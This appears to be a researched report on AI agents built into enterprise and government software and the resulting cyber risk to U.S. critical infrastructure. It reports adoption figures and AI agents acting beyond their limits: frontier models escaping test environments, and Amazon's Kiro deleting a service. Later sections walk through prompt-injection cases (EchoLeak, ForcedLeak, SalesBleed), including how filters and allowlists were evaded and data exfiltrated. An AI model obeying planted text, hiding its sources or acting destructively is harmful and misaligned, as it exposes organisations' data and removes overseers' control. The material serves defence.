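# AI agents in enterprise and government software and the cyber risk to U.S. critical infrastructure

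## What are embedded agents, and how does U.S. critical infrastructure depend on them?

An embedded agent is an AI program that a software vendor builds into one of its products. It can read data and take actions inside that product or in others connected to it. Most of these products are software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs on its own or rented servers and customers use over the internet. U.S. water utilities, hospitals, banks and government agencies buy SaaS for maintenance, billing, records and casework. When the vendor adds an agent, the customer also comes to rely on the companies that supply the agent's model, servers and links to other software. The customer may not have chosen any of these companies.

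In September 2026, U.S. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a telecommunications industry event that company heads should be thinking about "the agents that run on these systems and in your supply chain" and what those agents may access (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

### Critical infrastructure, IT and OT

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. That definition is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Software can qualify because the definition includes virtual systems and assets.

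Federal policy divides U.S. critical infrastructure into sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that there were still 16 in August 2026. The State of Maine lists them all. Seven are utilities and networks: energy, water and wastewater, dams, nuclear reactors and materials, transportation, communications, and information technology. Six are branches of business: financial services, food and agriculture, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industrial base, and commercial facilities such as shops and stadiums. The other three are healthcare and public health, government facilities, and emergency services. Each sector has a lead federal agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates work across all of them. Private companies own and run much of this infrastructure, so most federal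 programmes depend on the operators, the organisations that run the services, being willing to take part.

AI is not on the U.S. list of critical infrastructure sectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants it added, argues that AI is already used throughout public and private services and depends on a handful of models. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, disagrees. He told an airport security conference that AI is a product of critical infrastructure such as data centers and communications networks, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

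Sector labels do little to identify the systems that matter most, and the government has struggled to identify them for two decades. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Department of Homeland Security database listed 77,069 assets by 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, with 88 in the top tier. CISA has since narrowed its focus again, choosing about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems, Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. An inventory of dams and substations can easily miss a software company that hundreds of small utilities rely on. In its October 2026 strategic plan, CISA promises guidance on third-party dependencies but mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in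 new strategic plan*.

Each operator also has two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing, personnel files and maintenance records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor or run physical equipment. At a water utility, OT opens valves, starts pumps and doses chlorine. A break-in on the IT side may expose customer data or stop billing, while one on the OT side can change the water that reaches customers. Operators have traditionally kept the two networks apart. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), the Australian science agency CSIRO's review of AI security research, lists that separation among the old assumptions that AI now strains, along with predictable software behaviour and decisions at human speed.

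### What makes a program an agent

The fullest official description of an AI agent is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026 that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the U.S. National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes essentially six parts. The core is a model, usually a large language model, which reads and produces text. Instructions set the goal and the limits. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as "search past tickets" or "create a work order". Outside data is whatever the agent reads while working, from emails to equipment manuals. Memory carries notes from one step or job to the next. Permissions determine which records the agent may read and which it may change.

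These parts work in a loop. An event called a trigger, such as the arrival of a new ticket, starts it. The vendor's software combines the instructions, the ticket and any stored notes into one block of text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool. For a tool request, the software checks the agent's permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a set limit.

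The model does not access records directly, so a well-built product enforces permissions in the software around the model, where clever wording cannot override them. But the model receives both instructions and outside data as text, which makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text that the model treats as an instruction.

A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only writes an answer, and a person decides whether to act on it. Fixed automation does act, but only along a path that a developer wrote in advance, such as notifying the supervisor whenever a ticket says "pump" and its priority is "high". An agent is given a loose goal, such as the guidance's example, "minimise downtime for this server", and the model picks the steps as it goes. Some agents can also start other agents to handle parts of the job. Many products combine all three, and vendors use the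 word "agent" loosely, so the useful test is whether the model's output can change something before a person has looked at it.

U.S. federal documents since the autumn of 2026 may call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", because a White House executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to use those terms in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The federal usage can mislead, since AI developers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability. In a federal notice about software for utilities, "SI" can mean an ordinary ticketing assistant. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies "SI" even to a science programme that dates from November 2025. The order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for the time being, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*,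 but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

### One maintenance request at a water utility

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a utility technician at a booster station hears a pump vibrating. The technician opens the maintenance app on a phone, types two sentences and attaches a PDF bulletin from the pump's manufacturer. The app is part of a SaaS ticketing product, and the new ticket triggers an agent that the vendor has embedded in that product.

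The agent's software sends the ticket and the text of the PDF to a model provider, the company that supplies the model and runs it on its own or rented machines. The model returns a request for the pump's service history. That history is in another product, the utility's asset database, so the agent uses a connector, which is software that links an agent to a tool or data source. Many connectors follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

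The connector gets access to the database with an OAuth token, a digital credential that lets one application act in another without the user's password. The database issued the token months earlier, when a utility administrator clicked "allow" on a consent screen. The connector's account is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. It can be active at any hour, and nobody will notice unusual activity unless someone has set up a check for it.

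Based on the history, the model recommends replacing a bearing. The agent creates a work order, reserves the part and books a crew for Thursday. The ticketing product runs throughout on servers that its vendor rents from a cloud host. Control in this example would typically be divided as follows, though contracts and products differ.

| Link in the chain | Who controls it | What the utility can see |
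|---|---|---|
| Technician's phone and account | The utility | Sign-ins, device settings, the request itself |
| Ticketing product | The SaaS vendor; the utility manages its own settings and staff accounts | Its own tickets and whatever activity log the vendor offers, but not the code |
| Embedded agent | The vendor, which writes the standing instructions and defines the tools; the utility may be able to limit it or switch it off | Finished work orders and perhaps a list of actions, seldom the full text that went to the model |
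| Model | The model provider | At most a model name, if the vendor discloses it |
| Connector and its token | Whoever wrote the connector, often a third company; the utility can revoke the token | The original approval, and entries in the database's log under the connector's account |
| Cloud host | The hosting company, with the vendor as its tenant | Outages |

The utility can see less with each step away from its own staff. Thapa and colleagues list "black-box dependencies" as one of the constant conditions of infrastructure work. They contrast this with academic security research, which often assumes that the defender can inspect the model.

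Every row of the table is part of the utility's attack surface, the set of points at which someone can try to enter a system, influence it or extract data from it. Since the vendor added the agent, a PDF that a technician might read is also input to a program with permission to create work orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that each component of an agent widens the attack surface.

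The rows below the first show the utility's supply chain for this task. Thapa and colleagues define an AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and run the system, including training data, code libraries, hardware and update channels. They warn that a compromise there can create "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations", meaning that several organizations could fail at the same time because they depend on the same component. A utility three states away may share no pipes, network or staff with this one but still use the same ticketing vendor, model and cloud host.

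Nothing in the example reaches the OT network. The agent's last step is to display a work order, and a crew then isolates the pump. But people act on what they read on the screen. Thapa and colleagues describe a thought experiment, not based on a real incident, in which a grid operator's vendor-supplied assistant draws on a tampered document and recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired engineer accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The assistant doesn't need access to any controller, so a network diagram that cleanly separates IT from OT leaves out part of the problem.

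### Attacks on agents, attacks with agents, and plain misbehaviour

Discussions of "AI agents and cyber risk" run together three different dangers.

One risk is that an attacker exploits the access that someone else's agent already has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches across a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the insider does not. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Attackers can also target the components connected to an agent. In another scenario from the guidance, similar to the water utility's case, an agent sorts customer support tickets. An attacker compromises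 its third-party scheduling component, then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

An attack carried out with agents is different because the attacker supplies the agent and uses it to find weaknesses, write code or sift stolen files. The victim need not run any AI, so even a utility with paper work orders and an old remote-access server can be a target. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, addresses this danger by directing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to access computers or data illegally.

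An agent can also do harm without being attacked. In an example from the joint guidance, an agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart. There are real cases too, but they come from developers' tests rather than office software. Johnson noted in August 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, had escaped the closed environments in which developers test them and hacked live systems on the internet. By October, agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency had published voluntary guidance on hardening those environments, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The escapes show that capable agents can do damage without an adversary, but they can't be used to estimate how often a ticketing assistant with narrow permissions would do so.

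It is hard to judge embedded agents without separating attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. If the water utility switches off its ticketing agent, nobody can hijack that agent and it can't make mistakes of its own, but criminals who have their own agents are no worse off. Successful attacks by those criminals are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that embedding agents in business software was a mistake. Thapa and colleagues object to sorting attacks this way because it leaves out how failures spread from one organisation to the next. The objection is fair, and real incidents will also mix the two types, since an attacker's own agent may well write the text that hijacks the victim's. The joint guidance instead uses five risk categories, one of which covers both manipulated agents and agents that go wrong unaided.

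### Four claims inside one assumption

The usual worry is that AI agents will become a normal part of the software that infrastructure runs on, making the country more exposed to cyberattacks. This worry combines four claims, any of which could be false even if others are true.

1. Vendors will build agents into the software that operators and agencies buy. This is a claim about products on sale, and a vendor's announcement is weaker evidence for it than a shipped feature.

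2. Operators will use them, and for work that matters. A feature can ship and stay switched off. Washington has sent mixed signals here. Starks quotes Cairncross on the effort to get models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible", with the defence of systems in mind, while the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, two U.S. agencies among them, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

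3. Agents add routes of attack. The right comparison is with the same product minus its agent, since attackers could already steal passwords and breach SaaS vendors. A doctored PDF that produces a false work order would be a new route. A stolen administrator password that opens the same records as before would not, even if an agent happened to be running at the time.

4. Shared vendors spread the harm, so that one compromise reaches many operators. Breaches of ordinary software can spread this way as well, which leaves the question of how much an agent adds to the reach or the speed. Concentration also has a good side, because a vendor that finds a flaw in its agent can repair it for every customer at once.

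## Are vendors putting agents into the software that operators and agencies use?

Vendors are shipping agents, and large organisations are trying them, but there is much less evidence that infrastructure operators let agents act without a person's approval. Published adoption figures range from 15% to 81%, mostly because they measure different things, such as products that contain an agent or customers who have tried one. Hardly any count agents that can change a record before a person reviews the change.

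### Gartner's forecast

In August 2025, Gartner (2025), a technology research and advisory company, forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. Enterprise applications are the programs an organisation runs on, such as its billing, personnel and ticketing systems. The deadline is a few weeks away, and there appears to be no public count of applications to check the forecast against. Even with a count, the forecast would be hard to check because Gartner wrote "forty percent" near the top of its press release but "up to 40%" further down, which a rise to only 10% would satisfy.

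Gartner distinguishes agents from assistants, which depend on a person's input. Its example of a task-specific agent scans network traffic for signs of an intrusion and then starts the response. Gartner expected most enterprise applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025, and it calls the mistake of labeling assistants as agents "agentwashing." Counting agents by vendors' labels would therefore give too high a number.

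The company also has a stake in the subject. In the same release, it told software executives they had three to six months to settle on an agent strategy or risk falling behind, and it pointed clients to further reports. The forecast is good evidence of the advice vendors were getting in 2025, and that advice may have helped make the forecast come true.

A utility or hospital would learn little about its own exposure even from an exact count of applications with agents. A percentage of applications gives a little-used scheduling tool the same weight as a records system that hundreds of hospitals share, and it does not show whether customers have switched the agents on.

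### Pilots, deployments and disappointments

Customer surveys come closer to measuring actual use. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Seventy-five percent were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were deploying, piloting or even considering fully autonomous agents. Gartner analyst Max Goss attributed the hesitation to concerns about governance, immature technology and "agent sprawl". The survey is a year and a half old, and the field changes quickly.

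A more recently circulated figure is lower. Enterprise DNA, a website that compiles AI statistics, credits Gartner with finding that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. The site last checked that entry in May 2026. The 17% figure is probably so far below 75% because it leaves out pilots. The site also cites a KPMG survey of 2,145 business leaders in which the share of organisations whose employees had adopted agents rose from 23% to 56% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Organisations rarely change that fast, so a different question or sample may explain part of the jump.

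Some buyers have been disappointed. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 81% of marketing-technology leaders were piloting agents or already using them. Among those piloting or using agents, 45% said that vendors' agents did not perform as promised. Half of the leaders said their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Marketing departments can usually experiment more freely than a hospital or a water utility, so their adoption rate is a poor guide to adoption in infrastructure.

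Enterprise DNA also credits Gartner with a forecast that organisations will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. This is a prediction, so it deserves the same caution as the 40% forecast for applications.

### Federal civilian agencies

Federal agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, so their adoption is easier to study than private operators'. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the lists every year. The 2025 lists have 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

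GovExec puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at about 70%. All three give roughly the same total for 2025, so the difference must come from their 2024 totals. GovExec counts 1,757 entries for 2024, while the percentages in the Brookings analysis imply about 2,130.

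Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it began listing research and development projects that it used to leave out, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, and measured from the higher 2024 total, the increase falls to about 50%.

Most of the listed uses are not yet in daily use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were pilots or had not started, and FedScoop found that agencies had retired about 9% of all the uses they reported. That leaves roughly a third in full operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 uses "deployed or piloted", a figure that suggests wider adoption because it combines pilots with finished systems.

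Agents make up a small part of the lists. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which reports more AI uses than any other agency, labelled several of its 2025 entries "agentic", according to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. A year earlier, the whole federal government had listed only a handful of agents. At HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was piloting OpenAI's Deep Research, which reads large amounts of material and writes a report. Another HHS office planned an agent for responding to public-records requests, and the National Institutes of Health planned one to answer staff questions about ethics rules. All three mainly read and write text, and none clearly meets the test of changing something before a person has reviewed the change.

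The lists have the least detail on AI inside ordinary commercial software, where embedded agents would be. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including sorting incoming email, prioritising help-desk tickets, booking travel and managing security controls. OMB allows this because it considers AI too common in commercial products for agencies to list every instance. Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow all sell agents for this kind of work, so an agency could adopt one in dozens of offices and report it once.

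Agencies must still list "high-impact" uses individually. FedScoop describes these as uses in which AI is the principal basis for a decision or action, and they made up 12% of the 2025 total. But OMB's form has no fields for whether the AI can change records without approval, whether the vendor delivered the feature switched on, or whether the agency could have refused it. Those settings differ between products and can change with an update, so an agency or operator has to check them for each product it uses.

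Purchasing records do not show whether agencies have turned on the agents in the software available to them. The General Services Administration negotiates prices for the whole government, and a programme called FedRAMP reviews the security of cloud services. A price agreement or a FedRAMP authorisation makes a product easier for an agency to buy.

Chatbots have spread much further than agents. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. Vendors can therefore add agents later to products that federal employees already have. Contractors are also more often involved in mature projects. Brookings found that they had a part in about 63% of the AI uses for which agencies gave development details, and in 72% of those that were fully deployed.

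Staffing will affect how much freedom these tools get. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If the person who checked an assistant's drafts leaves and the drafts go out unchecked, the assistant has in effect become an agent, even though the vendor has not changed the software.

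### What the Pentagon's 103,000 agents are

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, is exempt from OMB's inventory, but its officials have reported large numbers for GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Google added Agent Designer to the platform on 10 March 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly 2026). The tool lets staff build their own agents for unclassified work by describing what they want in ordinary language.

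Less than five weeks later, staff had built more than 103,000 agents, according to an unnamed official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said 100,000 at a public event that month, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). In June, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands". The highest figure, more than half a million, is in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google sponsored.

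Many of these agents are rarely used. The official told Breaking Defense that staff were running about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages fewer than two sessions per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, a large share of the others must have gone unused.

The department also uses the word "agent" broadly. In the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, officials called the products "custom AI assistants" that can perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and serve whole teams. Their examples were writing after-action reports, turning images that contain sensitive but unclassified information into memos, and analysing financial data. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that some of the most popular agents draft standard staff documents, which a person is supposed to review. Gartner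 would probably classify many of these products as assistants rather than agents.

Breaking Defense contrasts them with Kiro, an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a whole software service as the best way to upgrade it. Kiro did not need a person's permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. A simple count of agents does not distinguish an agent with that much authority from one that drafts a memo.

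The 103,000 agents are also not embedded agents in the strict sense, because the department's own staff built them, using a tool that Google added to a product they already had. The figure is better evidence of how fast the number of agents grows once a vendor adds such a tool. According to Defense One, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had expected users to build a handful, but they built more than 40,000 in the first week.

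User counts are also inconsistent. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, attributes the figure in its title to another senior official. A platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had since it opened, so the two officials must have counted differently, or one was wrong.

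Leaders have told staff to use the platform, so high use does not show that staff find the agents valuable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the platform. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the time saved.

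The department still plans to go further. Mazol said the department would extend advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks, and Stanley said it was working out how to integrate agents into its workflows. Stanley's main worry was a shortage of computing power. "AI is getting put into everything," he said, according to Harper. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity."

### Utilities, hospitals and banks

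Evidence on private operators is too patchy to rank the sectors. The most detailed account for energy, water and communications comes from Australia. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 senior staff at 27 operators in those sectors, held between December 2025 and April 2026. The paper describes official adoption of advanced AI as cautious and tightly controlled, because regulators expect operators to know what their systems do and to be able to reconstruct events afterwards. Practice in the United States may differ, and the paper cautions that health and finance may not follow the same pattern.

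Claims about U.S. health and finance are bolder but less well supported. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank writes that agents have moved from pilots into operations in little over a year. She says hospitals use them for patient routing and medication management, and banks use them for fraud detection, loan approvals and trading, but she gives no counts. Banks had software that flagged fraud and placed trades long before language models, so some of her examples may not be agents in the sense used here. For energy, she mentions only "AI systems" that manage distribution, which could also describe older forecasting and control software.

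Ewbank's most concrete example is Amazon's Health AI agent. Amazon connected it to One Medical, its chain of clinics, and in early 2026 expanded it to more than 200 million Prime members. By her account, the agent can interpret lab results, manage appointments and support prescriptions without a clinician taking part in every routine exchange. If so, a large company has already shipped an agent with some authority to act in a critical infrastructure sector. The example does not show how many hospitals have let an agent write to their patient records.

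In federal records, Brookings counted 166 health and medical uses of AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, and 89 at HHS. The VA also accounts for most of the government's high-impact AI uses, according to FedScoop. AI is clearly used in important medical work, but these counts cover every kind of AI and do not separate out agents.

### Unapproved AI

Even if an operator turns down every vendor's agent, its staff may still use AI at work. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools their organisation has not approved. Managers at 26 of the 27 operators said it was common. The other operator had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. One manager put use at "close to 80 or 90% of people", and others reported it among administrators with high-level access to systems. Shadow AI continued after employers had supplied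 approved tools.

The unapproved use was almost entirely people typing into public chatbots. The researchers found no unapproved use of agents and no unapproved use in safety-critical work, and nobody reported a major incident. For now, the main dangers are that staff send sensitive data outside the organisation or rely on a wrong answer, with no record of either. However, the managers were estimating, and they cannot see use on personal phones or at home.

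The study's researchers list "unassessed capability expansion" among the ways shadow AI weakens security, meaning that AI features inside other software bring in risks nobody has assessed. For example, a ticketing product might pass a utility's security review one year and gain an agent in an update the next. The utility would then have an agent it never chose, and its managers could say in good faith on a survey that they use none. Surveys of operators may therefore undercount embedded agents, even though vendors' labels overcount them.

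## How can outside text take control of an embedded agent?

An outsider can take control of an embedded agent by writing text that the agent will read during its normal work. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or access to the vendor's servers. Researchers have demonstrated this against Microsoft and Salesforce products using only an email or an entry in a public web form. The vendors fixed those flaws, but nobody has yet removed the underlying weakness, which lies in how language models process text.

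### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

An agent's model receives instructions and outside documents together as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It builds its whole reply, including any request to run a tool, by repeatedly calculating which token is likely to come next. The software can label one part of the sequence as instructions and another as an attachment, but the labels are tokens too. Training makes the model more likely to follow the text labeled as instructions, but the model can still follow a sentence in the attachment.

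Web developers had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a customer's surname, and the code behind the page pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or change an entire database.

Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. Because the command is already fixed, the database engine treats any SQL typed into the surname box as a surname and does not run it.

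David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two attacks can mislead developers. They have a similar cause, in that a stranger supplies data and the software acts on it as a command. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing data separately from the command, but a language model has no separate slot for data. They can train models to favour instructions over documents, mark the documents as data, or scan them for suspicious text. In David C's view, all three try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make.

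David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check who is asking. David C argues that with a language model, they can only reduce the chance of an attack and limit the damage. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a mathematical proof, and David C says only that full mitigation "may never" come. The history of SQL injection is not reassuring. Those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because websites adopted databases faster than their developers adopted protections.

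### From a planted document to a false work order

The water utility's maintenance request can show how an indirect prompt injection works from start to finish. In this version, a criminal has tampered with the PDF bulletin about the pump.

The criminal first puts instructions for the model into the PDF and gets the file to where a technician will find it, perhaps by email or on a website that resembles the manufacturer's. This doesn't require an account at the utility. The instructions can be in tiny or white type, or on a page that nobody reads.

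The next step is retrieval, since planted text has no effect until the agent's software loads it. Here the technician completes that step for the criminal by attaching the PDF to the ticket. Other products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a large collection of messages and files for passages similar in meaning to the user's question. An attacker then has to guess what people will ask about so that the planted text matches their questions.

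The third step, interpretation, often fails. The model may treat the planted sentence as part of the bulletin, and then nothing happens. But it may treat the sentence as part of its job, especially if the wording resembles an ordinary work instruction.

If the injection works, the model's next output is a tool call, such as a request to create a work order that takes a healthy pump out of service. The agent's software confirms that the agent is allowed to create work orders, but it cannot distinguish a request prompted by the PDF from one prompted by the technician.

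The attack puts a false work order in the utility's schedule, under the agent's name and in the usual format. How much harm the attacker can then do depends on the agent's permissions. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that an attack on a chatbot would usually end with a bad answer on a screen. An agent's actions also affect its later work, because it may read its own false work order the following week and plan around it.

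If an agent with memory saves the planted instruction as a note, the instruction remains after the ticket is closed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which the harm comes weeks after the planting, which makes it hard for an investigator to connect the two. The survey cites one experiment, MINJA, that used only ordinary queries and succeeded in planting entries in agents' memories 98.2% of the time. That figure does not measure how often harm would follow.

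Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack on agents' tools to "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of the people it is supposed to work for. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have sorted some differently, but the finding fits David C's account of why the weakness exists.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send information outside the organisation. A stranger's text can direct such an agent to find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft, and Willison considers the ability to send information out generally the easiest to remove.

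It can be hard to find every way data can leave, though. Many agents display their answers in a web page, and those answers can include images. To show an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. A planted instruction can make the model include an image whose address names the attacker's server and contains private data. The browser then sends that data to the attacker when it requests the image, even if the user clicks nothing.

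The trifecta describes data theft, but infrastructure operators also face the risk that an attacker will alter their records. The false work order at the water utility requires only untrusted text and permission to change a record, so it would work without an outward channel. A utility that blocked every way for data to leave its ticketing product would protect its customers' data but leave its maintenance schedule open to tampering.

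### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions, since anyone can send an employee an email.

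*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written by the vulnerability's discoverers, gives the fullest account of the attack. The attacker had to send one email, from any address, and an employee then had to ask Copilot a question to which the email looked relevant. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, which is why researchers call the attack "zero-click".

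To make retrieval likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on common office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in each section. A question on any of those subjects could bring the email into Copilot's working text.

The email also had to get past several of Microsoft's defences. A filter scanned incoming text for planted instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links and images written in a less common format. The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on the list that would fetch content from any other server, and they sent the data out through it. They also told Copilot never to refer to the email, so that its answer would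 not list the email as a source.

An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's current working text, including the chat so far, the documents and messages it had just retrieved, and details such as the user's name and organisation. Each attack could therefore reach only what the employee's question had brought up, although that could easily include a contract or a personnel file. Ravia describes Copilot as a chatbot, so EchoLeak is evidence about stealing data, not about changing records.

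Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that customers did not need to do anything. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack before the patch.

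There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak maliciously, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in its subtitle, which is true in the sense that the researchers broke a commercial product rather than a laboratory model. Aim's account of the mechanism is detailed enough to be convincing, but its broader warnings about other products deserve some caution because the company was also promoting its own protection against such attacks.

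### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with its customer relationship management (CRM) software, where organisations keep contacts, accounts and sales records. Noma Security, another security company, discovered the ForcedLeak flaw in Agentforce and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries in a public web form into sales leads in the CRM.

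The attacker only had to fill in the form and put instructions in its description field. The text sat in the CRM as ordinary data until an employee asked the agent about that lead. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the agent then carried out both the employee's request and the planted instructions. It searched the CRM for lead information and produced an image request that sent the results to the attacker's server. Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included an expired domain, according to Çelebi (2025), and that domain would have remained trusted after someone else registered it.

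On 8 September 2025, Salesforce began enforcing its list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, which stopped agents from sending output to any other address. No theft through ForcedLeak appears to be publicly known. Aim Labs called the attack a variant of EchoLeak. In both, a stranger's text comes in through a normal business channel and private data leaves in a request for an image.

A year later, Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, got into Agentforce through the same kind of web form. The team called the attack SalesBleed and reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed it on 18 August, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). It is the best-documented comparable case of 2026, though there is no common measure for judging whether it is the most serious.

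SalesBleed got around the trusted-address control that Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak. It used the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's address before connecting to it. Whoever runs the DNS server for a domain can see the names that computers look up there, so an attacker who runs one can collect data hidden in those names, even if no page or image ever loads.

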